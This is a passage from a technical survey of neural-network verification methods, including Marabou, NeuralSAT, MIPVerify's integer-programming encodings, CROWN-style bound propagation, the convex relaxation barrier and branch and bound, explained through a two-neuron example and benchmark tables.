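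The DeepSoI method replaced Reluplex's repair procedure, which fixes one broken ReLU at a time and, in the two-neuron example, moved the error of 0.5 to the other neuron. DeepSoI adds up the errors of all the ReLUs and uses a partly random search to try to reduce the total. If it has to split, it chooses the ReLU with the greatest estimated effect on that total. Wu and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed the Reluplex procedure.

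The Marabou 2.0 paper compares that version with an early version of Marabou on 745 instances from four applications, using a single processor core. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 instances and at least ten times as fast on 263. Typical peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. The early version already had some network-level bounds, so these figures don't measure the full improvement over Reluplex.

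Marabou can also produce proofs that another program can check, which partly addresses the worry about rounding. When a case has no solution, Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that some weighted sum of the equations contradicts the bounds on the variables. In the two-neuron example with both neurons on, adding the equations gives y = 2·x1, which is impossible when y is at least 2.5 and x1 is at most 1. Checking the sum is far easier than finding it. A full certificate contains one such sum for every case the search ruled out. Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu instances, covering more than 1.46 million cases in total.

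### NeuralSAT and clause learning

Much of the speed of modern SAT solvers comes from clause learning. When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the guesses responsible and records a new clause that rules out that combination in the rest of the search.

The two-neuron query y ≥ 2.5 shows how clauses arise in a solver that splits neurons without first tightening the bounds:

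- The solver guesses that neuron 1 is off. Then y = r2, which is at most 2, so it learns the clause "neuron 1 is on".
- With neuron 1 on, it guesses that neuron 2 is off. Then y = r1, which is again at most 2, so it learns "neuron 2 is on".
- The two clauses now force both neurons on. Then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, and there are no guesses left to change. The query has no solution.

This example is too small for the clauses to save any work. In a larger network, suppose the solver guesses that neuron 3 is on and then derives that neurons 1 and 2 cannot both be on, whether or not neuron 3 is. It records the clause "neuron 1 is off or neuron 2 is off". Later, when it tries neuron 3 off and neuron 1 on, the clause implies that neuron 2 must be off, so the solver can skip the branch where neuron 2 is on without solving another linear program.

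Reluplex could jump back past irrelevant splits, but it did not keep the reason for a contradiction as a reusable clause. Duong and colleagues trace this to its central design choice, handling ReLUs inside the theory solver. This meant that the SAT engine did not have to list every on/off pattern, but also that it could not learn from contradictions. Their tool, NeuralSAT, restores that ability by giving the SAT engine a variable for each neuron, true for on and false for off. Its theory solver combines linear programming with bounds for the whole network to reject impossible combinations of neuron states. It also reports any neuron whose state the bounds already determine.

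NeuralSAT can also abandon a search that is going badly and restart with a different order of guesses, keeping the clauses it has learned. On 60 deliberately hard image-classification instances, it proved 58 with up to three restarts and 38 without them. Duong and colleagues present this 53% improvement as evidence for combining clause learning with restarts, but they never switched clause learning off, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed. The leading verifier α,β-CROWN, which learned no clauses, solved all 60.

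The comparison with Marabou is also hard to interpret. Marabou did slightly better on the small networks but could not handle the larger image classifiers, which NeuralSAT handled well. NeuralSAT also had GPU-based bounds for large networks, which may account for much of the difference.

Duong and colleagues offer another argument, based on the number of patterns a clause excludes. On their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause involved 16 neurons and so ruled out 2^62,448 patterns, or one in 65,536 of the total. A single clause of this length does little by itself, so the benefit depends on learning many clauses that apply in the parts of the search space that the solver explores.

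Later work made more use of neurons that become stable during the search. A neuron may be unstable over the whole input region but have only one possible state once the solver has fixed the states of a few others. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) added a way to detect such neurons, as well as parallel processing. NeuralSAT adopted neuron stability, a parallel search and new restart strategies the same year. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), its developers credit these changes with a significant improvement.

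The approach is still in use. Ladner and colleagues list NeuralSAT, which still combines clause learning with network-level bounds, in fourth place among the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. Marabou did not take part that year. Research on clause learning also continues. *PICID* (2025) covers clauses derived from proofs, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers the use of learned conflicts in incremental verification.

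## Verification as mixed-integer programming

Katz and colleagues wrote a new solver for neural networks. Other groups translated verification into a mixed-integer program (MIP) and solved it with general-purpose optimisation software such as Gurobi. A MIP is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, these are binary variables, one per unstable neuron, equal to 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes this formulation as the basis of many verification algorithms.

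### Encoding a ReLU

Suppose a neuron's input z lies between known bounds l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. As before, r is the neuron's output. With a binary variable δ, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ z
- r ≤ u·δ
- r ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the first and third inequalities force r = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes r ≤ z − l, which holds anyway because z is never below l. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force r = z, the first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third reduces to r ≤ u. A stable neuron, which is always on or always off, is already linear and needs no binary variable.

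These inequalities form a mixed-integer program when combined with the input region, the weighted sums of each layer and the negation of the property. The solutions of this program are exactly the counterexamples. The solver can also maximise an output, or look for the smallest input change that alters a classification. Max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several values, have a similar encoding. Smooth activation functions such as the logistic curve cannot be encoded exactly in this way.

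### The triangle relaxation

A MIP solver begins by letting every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. To see what this allows, multiply the third inequality by −l and the fourth by u, both positive numbers, and add them. The terms in δ cancel, leaving

r ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

On a graph of r against z, this is the area below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, it encloses a triangle whose two lower sides are the ReLU's graph. No set of linear constraints on z and r alone can be tighter. The literature calls this the triangle relaxation, or the Planet relaxation after Rüdiger Ehlers's 2017 verifier Planet, which used it.

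In the two-neuron example, z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2, so r1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and r2 ≤ z2/2 + 1. Adding these gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The relaxation reaches 3 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where each δ is 0.75 and each neuron outputs 1.5 instead of the 1 that a real ReLU would output. This bound is tighter than the 4 from bounding r1 and r2 separately, but it doesn't prove the claim y ≤ 2.5.

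The solver fixes one binary variable at 0 and then at 1, and solves a linear program for each case. If the bound for a case is still too high, it splits that case on another binary variable.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| undecided | undecided | 3 |
| off | undecided | 2 |
| on | undecided | 3 |
| on | off | 2 |
| on | on | 2 |

The second, fourth and fifth rows cover every input, so y never exceeds 2 and the claim holds. Solving five linear programs saves no work here compared with checking the four patterns one by one. In a larger network, however, a case needs no more splitting once its bound proves the claim, even if many of its neurons are still undecided.

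### Why the bounds must be tight

The triangle has area −l·u/2, so doubling both bounds makes it four times as large. If the two-neuron example used bounds of −10 and 10 instead of −2 and 2, the relaxed inequalities would be r1 ≤ z1/2 + 5 and r2 ≤ z2/2 + 5, and the first upper bound on y would be 11 rather than 3. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable, which adds an unnecessary binary variable.

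Very large constants are also numerically risky. By default, Gurobi accepts a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. If u is a million, a δ of 0.00001 counts as 0, but the third inequality still lets r be as large as 10.

### Progressive bound tightening

Tighter bounds take longer to compute, so *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) proposed computing them only for the neurons that need them.

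Their fastest method for bounding a neuron's pre-activation z is interval arithmetic. For the upper bound on z, it uses the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. It treats these inputs as independent, which is correct for the first layer but makes the bounds increasingly loose in deeper ones. The slower method maximises and minimises z with linear programs that include the triangle relaxations of all earlier neurons.

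The verifier, MIPVerify, first bounds each neuron's input with interval arithmetic. If the bounds show that the neuron is always on or always off, MIPVerify stops refining them, because more precise bounds would not change the encoding. Otherwise it uses linear programming. Suppose the two-neuron example had a second layer containing a neuron with input z3 = r1 + r2 − 3.5. Interval arithmetic lets r1 and r2 both reach 2, so z3 could be as high as 0.5 and the neuron looks unstable. The linear program limits r1 + r2 to 3, so z3 is at most −0.5 and the neuron is always off. If the bias were −5 instead of −3.5, interval arithmetic would have been enough. Tjeng and colleagues noted that faster bounding methods of intermediate precision could be used between these two steps.

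The verifier applies the same idea to the output layer, where it discards any label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score.

Two other choices affected speed more. MIPVerify computes its bounds only for images close to the one being verified, and uses separate values for l and u. Three of the four earlier MIP verifiers used −M and M instead, where M is the larger of −l and u. None of the four had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues estimated the difference by removing one feature at a time from their own tool. The test network had 4,804 ReLUs and classified handwritten digits.

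| Version | Mean time for bounds | Mean time to solve | Mean cases explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.4 s | 0.08 s | 2 |
| Linear programming without interval arithmetic first | 7.7 s | 0.11 s | 2 |
| Bounds valid for all images | 1.5 s, after 3,593 s of preparation | 56 s | 650 |
| −M and M in place of l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 |

Progressive tightening roughly halved the total time. The symmetric constants made the verifier about 1,300 times slower, which suggests that much of integer programming's poor early reputation for verification came from weak encodings.

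### What the 2017 verifier could prove

Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on classifiers for two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). They used eight processor cores and usually allowed 20 minutes per image. The table gives the adversarial error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change of at most ε to each pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Where the table gives a range, the verifier ran out of time on some images. The table also gives the average number of unstable neurons per test image, counting every neuron that the verifier could not prove stable.

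| Network | ε | ReLUs | Unstable | Mean time | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 9.74% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| Same design, different training | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
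| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 22 s | 49.84–50.20% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 77.29–77.60% |

The largest network had more than 300 times as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network, and the verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But fewer than 2% of its ReLUs were unstable (about 89% were always on and 9% always off), so the network was nearly linear around any one image. It also misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images. The network with 500 ReLUs took 20 times as long per image, because about 60% of its neurons were unstable. All these networks were trained for robustness in some way, which tends to leave fewer neurons unstable.

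On most of the networks, the typical image needed no splitting. For the small convolutional network in the third row, the solver settled over 95% of the images without fixing any binary variables. A few hard images accounted for most of the splitting.

For that network and the one with two hidden layers, the verifier found either a proof or a counterexample for every test image. According to Tjeng and colleagues, nobody had previously determined the exact adversarial error of an MNIST classifier for changes of this kind. Verifying the full test set took about ten hours. They could also use the exact figures to check projected gradient descent, a widely used attack that repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. At ε = 0.1, the attack found an adversarial error of 4.11% for the small convolutional network, close to the true 4.38%. On a network of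 the same design trained for changes of up to 0.4, it found 39.22% where the true figure was 48.98%, so the attack alone would have made nearly a tenth of the test images look robust when they were not.

On the network with 500 ReLUs, MIPVerify ran out of time on 372 images that an earlier incomplete method had proved robust. Setting the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second's to zero reduced the mean time on this network from 312 to 70 seconds and barely changed its accuracy. On the small convolutional network, the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK were slower than Gurobi, with Cbc taking about five times as long and GLPK ten times as long.

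Tjeng and colleagues also reported that MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that would make a network choose a given wrong label. The networks were small MNIST classifiers with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The exact speedup is uncertain because they took the Reluplex times from Weng and colleagues instead of running both tools on the same machine, though hardware alone probably doesn't explain a difference this large. On the same networks, the best lower bound from incomplete methods was less than half the true smallest change, so those methods would have certified a network robust up to 0.1 only up to about 0.05.

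### Stronger encodings and their cost

The triangle is the tightest possible relaxation of a neuron when only z is known. But z is a weighted sum of several inputs, and the triangle ignores their individual values. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, showed how loose this can make the bound. For a neuron that sums n inputs, each between −γ and γ, the true output and the upper bound from the tightest relaxation over the individual inputs are both 0 at some points where the triangle allows an output as high as γn/2.

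For example, the first neuron in the two-neuron example has input 0 at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, but the triangle allows r1 to be as large as 1. Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, r1 cannot exceed 1 + x2, which is 0 at this point. Similarly, r2 cannot exceed 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2, which proves the claim y ≤ 2.5 without fixing any binary variable.

One way to get this precision for every neuron is to give it two copies of its inputs, one for the on case and one for the off case. The number of variables then grows with the product of the widths of neighbouring layers, so two layers of 1,000 neurons need about a million variables between them instead of a thousand. Anderson and colleagues found an equally tight encoding that adds no variables but has one inequality for every subset of a neuron's inputs. A neuron with n inputs therefore has 2^n inequalities, too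 many for any solver to hold. Their method starts with the ordinary encoding, solves the relaxation, and adds only inequalities that the current solution violates, called cuts. It can find the most violated inequality quickly because it can decide separately for each input whether it belongs in the subset.

They tested the encodings on an MNIST network with 692 ReLUs, using 100 queries at ε = 0.1 and a 30-minute time limit. The average times below are geometric means, which give less weight to extreme values.

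| Encoding | Standard training | Training that favours small weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the new cuts | 174 s | 9 s |
| Ordinary, with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Two copies of the inputs | 890 s | 1,120 s |

On the normally trained network, the ordinary encoding with Gurobi's own cuts failed to finish 79 of the 100 queries, and without any cuts it finished none. The new cuts helped a lot, but three minutes is still a long time for a network of this size. Only about 28% of the normally trained network's ReLUs were provably stable, compared with 73% in the network trained to have small weights.

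An encoding that is perfect for each neuron may not be perfect for the whole network. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that the relaxation can still mix on/off patterns that no single input produces. The two added inequalities happen to give the exact maximum in the two-neuron example, but deeper networks usually still need splits.

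### Integer programming in the tools of 2026

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. VNN-COMP 2026 included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the survey reports that the leading verifiers no longer rely solely on compact integer programs. Some use cuts from a MIP solver to tighten bounds that they compute by other, faster methods.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) remains useful on smaller networks and on parts of larger problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the VNN-COMP 2026 winner, switches to a MIP formulation for smaller networks and supplies it with tight bounds from its own bound propagation. The runner-up, vibecheck, also uses MIP solving. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, can split a problem and pass individual subproblems to a MIP solver.

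Researchers have recently tried to use fewer binary variables. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) concerns partial MIP, which keeps binary variables for a few chosen ReLUs and relaxes the rest. *SART* (2026) proposes a reformulation to reduce the number of binary variables.

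## Bounding a network's output by propagating linear bounds

Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on a network's output without a solver, using a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that runs through the layers. These limits are often looser than the bounds a MIP solver gets by solving linear programs, but a graphics chip can compute thousands of them at once. Ladner and colleagues list this technique as the core of α,β-CROWN.

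### Intervals

The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. MIPVerify used it as a quick first step. In the two-neuron example, interval arithmetic places y between 0 and 4. This upper bound is as loose as the one Reluplex gets from a single equation.

That limit is twice the true maximum because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this with the same two sums and no ReLUs. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the total lies between −2 and 2, but adding the two intervals gives −4 to 4.

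The excess can grow exponentially with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this when they divided handwritten-digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer between two GPUs. To reduce communication between the GPUs, they replaced some of the tighter bounds inside the network with intervals. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 on a network of depth four and by up to 792 on one of depth six. The bounds were still valid, but so wide that they could prove almost nothing.

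### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps the link between neurons by writing every value as a linear expression in the inputs, plus an error term for each unstable neuron. When z lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU's graph fits between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1. The output is therefore z/2 + ½ + e/2, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Adding the two neurons gives

y = x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2,

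which lies between −1 and 3. The x2 terms have cancelled, which could not happen with intervals, and the upper bound has dropped from 4 to 3. The lower bound has become worse, however, because the line z/2 runs below zero when z is negative.

The verifiers AI² and DeepZ, both from 2018, used zonotopes. Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues presented alongside their hardness theorem, in effect used them too. The extra precision takes more computation because the expressions gain terms at every layer. For L layers of p neurons, the work grows like L·p² with intervals and like L²·p³ with zonotopes, according to *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023).

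### The backward pass of CROWN and DeepPoly

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that no longer requires the two lines to be parallel. DeepPoly, published in 2019, does the same. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l and u, the output r satisfies

- r ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l), the line above
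- r ≥ α·z, the line below, with any slope α from 0 to 1

A stable neuron needs no approximation. For an unstable neuron, the upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation. The triangle has two lower sides, but CROWN uses a single lower line so that each substitution produces one linear expression.

To find an upper bound on an output, the method works backwards from the output to the input:

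1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values r.
2. Replace each r that has a positive coefficient with its line above, and each r that has a negative coefficient with its line below.
3. Replace each z with its weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Set every input with a positive coefficient to its highest allowed value and every other input to its lowest.

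A lower bound uses the opposite line in step 2 and the opposite values in step 5. If each input can differ by at most ε from a given point, step 5 amounts to evaluating the expression at that point and adding ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

In the two-neuron example, y = r1 + r2 and both coefficients are positive. The lines above are z1/2 + 1 and z2/2 + 1, so

y ≤ z1/2 + z2/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

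This is the bound that the linear program found in the previous section, obtained here by substitution alone.

Choosing each neuron's line by the sign of its coefficient keeps the bound valid. If the output were r1 − r2, a larger r2 would make it smaller, so an upper bound would need the line below for the second neuron. With slope 0, that line gives r1 − r2 ≤ z1/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum. Using the line above for both neurons would give r1 − r2 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, which is false at x1 = x2 = 1. In a deeper network, the choice depends on the sign of the collected coefficient, which may differ from the sign of any single weight.

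Both lines depend on l and u, so the method has to bound every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. It works layer by layer from the second, treating each neuron as an output and running a backward pass from it. Passing back through one layer for n neurons at once means multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications. Deeper neurons need longer passes, so the total for m layers grows like m²·n³. For an ACAS Xu network, that is roughly six million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

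Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to search for the largest ε at which they could prove an image safe. On one processor core, the search took under four seconds per image for a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and about a minute for a colour-image classifier with more than 10,000 neurons. CROWN certified changes about 20% larger than Fast-Lin on a four-layer network and 26% larger on a seven-layer one.

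The method also extends to smooth activation functions, which a MIP cannot encode exactly, because the method needs only a line above the curve and a line below it. Where the logistic curve bends downwards, for example, a tangent lies above it and the straight line between its end points lies below. NeVer had to cover the same curve with a row of boxes. Zhang and colleagues put the extra running time for such functions at about 20%.

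### Optimising the slopes with α-CROWN

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid line below the ReLU, but some give much tighter bounds than others. CROWN sets the slope to 1 if u is at least −l, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In the two-neuron example, u and −l are both 2, so CROWN uses slope 1 for both neurons.

| Slope of both lower lines | y is at least | Lower bound on y |
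|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2·x1 | −2 |
| ½ | x1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true minimum is 0, so CROWN's rule gives the worst bound in the table, while even interval arithmetic gives the exact value. The rule sets each neuron's slope separately, but the best slope depends on how the rest of the network combines that neuron with others.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) made the slopes adjustable. Its method, α-CROWN, computes a bound, works out how the bound would change with each slope, and moves all the slopes a little in the direction that improves it. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, α-CROWN moves it back to the nearer end. This is the gradient method used to train neural networks, applied to the slopes while the weights stay fixed. In the example, if each step lowered both slopes by 0.25, the bound would rise from −2 to 0 in four steps. The optimisation can stop at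 any point because the bound is always valid.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the slopes correspond to variables in the dual of the linear program built from triangle relaxations. The best slopes therefore give exactly the linear program's bound if both methods start from the same l and u for every neuron.

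α-CROWN can do better than that, because slopes in the early layers also affect l and u in the later ones. Tighter values of l and u shrink the later triangles, which tightens the output bound further. A linear program has to treat l and u as constants, since making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. In an example that Xu and colleagues plotted, α-CROWN began well behind the linear program and soon overtook it. Solving a new linear program with the improved l and u then gained only slightly more. They put the speed advantage over linear programming at one to two orders of magnitude. The developers of α,β-CROWN wrote in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) that they therefore did not use a linear-programming solver to tighten bounds.

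The slopes don't affect the upper bound on y in the example. Both coefficients are positive, so the pass uses only the upper lines, and the bound stays at 3.

### Why the method suits GPUs

A GPU has thousands of small processors and works best when they all perform the same operation on different numbers. A backward pass fits this pattern because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, whose entries can be computed independently. Verifiers can use the same software libraries as neural network training, including the code that computes gradients. They can also stack many problems into one batch, such as different images or different parts of an input region. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of regions at once on one GPU.

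Linear-programming solvers are much harder to run this way, since most of their running time goes to steps that must be done in order. In the simplex method, each pivot depends on the result of the one before, and two similar problems may also need quite different sequences of pivots.

Propagating linear bounds takes so little computation that memory becomes the limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The weights took about 4 GB, but computing bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs needed almost 27 GB at its peak. α-CROWN also stores slopes for each neuron in each problem of the batch. For a small digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, a batch of 4,096 problems used about 1.5 GB, nearly all of it for slopes. Dividing the weights between two GPUs saved no memory in that case.

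### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had proposed many fast verifiers that differed in the lines they used to bound each activation function. Salman and colleagues investigated how closely such verifiers could approach the exact answer with better lines and better optimisation.

Salman and colleagues considered every method that separately replaces each activation function with a convex region containing its graph. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) For a ReLU with known input bounds l and u, the smallest such region is the triangle. The best possible result therefore comes from using triangles everywhere, computing the tightest l and u for each neuron by linear programming, and solving one more linear program for the output. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that it applies to several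 verifiers of the time that solved a dual problem instead, even if the dual is derived from the exact ReLU rather than a relaxation of it.

α-CROWN does not escape it either. It can beat a linear program that uses loose values of l and u, but not one that uses the tightest values at every layer. In the two-neuron example l and u are already exact, so the barrier is at 3 and the true maximum at 2.

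To see how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the best relaxation on networks of up to several layers. Each image required two linear programs for nearly every neuron, and the experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact column comes from MIPVerify with an hour per problem, and it gives a range where the solver ran out of time. The last two columns show each relaxed method's guaranteed upper bound on the network's adversarial error.

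| Training | ε | Exact adversarial error | Best relaxation | Fast propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To improve relaxed bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| To improve relaxed bounds | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

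In the first row, the best relaxation closed only 35–40% of the gap between fast propagation and the exact answer. It failed to certify at least an eighth of the robust test images. These networks have only 200 ReLUs, so the relaxation can be loose even on small, shallow networks.

A second experiment measured the largest ε that each method could certify, using ten images from each of two datasets. The certified value was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful attack on digit classifiers with ordinary training or training on attacked images, and 1.5 to 2 times smaller on colour-image classifiers. The attack may have missed smaller changes that would also have worked, which could explain some of this gap. The exact results in the table avoid this problem and support the same conclusion.

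The last two rows are much closer to the exact answer because training had adjusted those networks to make the relaxation tight. Salman and colleagues acknowledged that the barrier may matter little if developers can train a network with verification in mind. But they had shown that choosing better lines would not be enough for networks trained in other ways.

### Ways past the barrier

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately and use no information about its input except l and u. Methods that use more information about how the neurons relate can give tighter bounds.

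One approach relaxes several neurons jointly. In the two-neuron example, z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2, so both the sum and the difference lie between −2 and 2. This excludes the point z1 = z2 = 2, which separate bounds would allow. If both neurons are on, r1 + r2 equals z1 + z2, which is at most 2. If at most one is on, r1 + r2 is still at most 2 because neither input exceeds 2. The constraint r1 + r2 ≤ 2 therefore holds for every input and immediately proves that y ≤ 2.5.

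The verifiers kPoly and PRIMA derive constraints of this kind for groups of neurons. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) ranks both among the strongest incomplete verifiers and confirms that they can pass the barrier. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and a group of k neurons has 2^k on/off patterns, so a tool has to keep the groups small and select which ones to use.

A verifier can also pass the barrier one neuron at a time by considering the individual inputs that make up z. Anderson and colleagues' inequalities for integer programs, which gave y ≤ 2 in the previous section, do this. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds similar inequalities into a fast propagation method, which outperformed the best possible method subject to the barrier in the paper's experiments.

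Semidefinite programming, which is more general than linear programming but takes more computation, can also represent interactions between neurons in the same layer. Salman and colleagues noted that it gives tighter bounds than triangles on some networks and looser bounds on others, such as those where a layer has only one neuron. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes to its bound propagation with the methods GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

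### Sound but incomplete

Bound propagation is sound because every step preserves a true inequality. Each line lies above or below the ReLU, choosing the line for each neuron by the sign of its coefficient preserves the inequality's direction, and the last step finds the exact maximum of a linear expression over the region. This reasoning assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors in a program need separate treatment.

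Bound propagation is incomplete because a property it fails to prove may be either true or false. In the two-neuron example, the bound y ≤ 3 proves neither y ≤ 2.5, which is true, nor y ≤ 1.5, which is false. A verifier can then run the network on an input where the bound is largest, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The output there is 2, which refutes y ≤ 1.5 but leaves y ≤ 2.5 undecided. Such a trial can also miss a counterexample that exists.

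Tighter relaxations reduce the number of undecided cases. But verification is NP-hard, so the backward pass, which takes polynomial time, cannot settle every case unless P = NP. CROWN and DeepPoly also finish after a fixed number of operations, so, as *Beta-CROWN* points out, extra running time cannot improve their bounds.

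## How branch and bound makes fast bounds complete

Branch and bound lets a fast but incomplete method use extra running time. When a bound is too loose to settle a property, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. These bounds are usually tighter, and the verifier keeps splitting until it has settled every case. MIP solvers search the same way but solve a linear program for each case. Many recent verifiers use bound propagation instead, which lets a GPU process large batches of cases at once.

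### The algorithm

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, set out branch and bound as a general framework for verifying networks. To prove that an output never exceeds some limit, a verifier can proceed as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound on the output over the whole input region. If it is within the limit, the property holds. Otherwise, put the region on a list of open cases.
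2. Take a case from the list and split it into smaller cases that together cover it.
3. Run the network on a few inputs from each new case. If any output exceeds the limit, return that input as a counterexample.
4. Compute an upper bound for each new case. Discard the case if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise add it to the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty, which proves the property.

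The proof is sound because no discarded case contains a counterexample and the cases together cover the whole region. If each split fixes the state of a neuron, the search must also end, for the same reason as in Reluplex.

The designer of a verifier still has to decide which open case to take next, how to split it and how to bound it. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, two verifiers built as SMT solvers, are particular combinations of these choices. They then combined better choices in their own verifier, BaBSB.

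| | Reluplex | Planet | BaBSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next case | No priority | No priority | The case with the worst bound |
| Split | A ReLU that needed too many repairs | Any undecided ReLU | The input that improves a quick trial bound most |
| Relaxation of a ReLU | r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u | The triangle | The triangle, with l and u recomputed for every case |

Bunel and colleagues found that BaBSB settled 98.4% of 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks within an hour each, while Reluplex settled 79.3% within two hours. BaBSB averaged 1.81 seconds per case, against 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it needed far fewer cases. Recomputing l and u accounted for much of the gain. Choosing inputs by trial bounds, instead of always halving the widest one, cut the number of cases by another factor of ten.

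A verifier's running time is the number of cases multiplied by the time per case. BaBSB reduced the number of cases by spending more time on each. Later verifiers greatly reduced the time per case, and researchers then looked for ways to reduce the number of cases again without adding much time to each.

### The two-neuron example

CROWN's upper bound of 3 on y is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier splits on neuron 1. In one case the neuron is off and r1 is 0, and in the other it is on and r1 equals z1. Neuron 2 keeps its upper line z2/2 + 1 until the verifier splits on it too.

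| Case | y is at most | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | z2/2 + 1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |

The verifier can discard the case z1 ≤ 0 straight away, but it must split z1 ≥ 0 again before it can discard both halves. The three discarded cases cover the square, which proves the claim. A MIP solver gets the same five bounds by solving five linear programs, whereas the verifier computes each with only a few substitutions.

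### Splitting inputs or neurons

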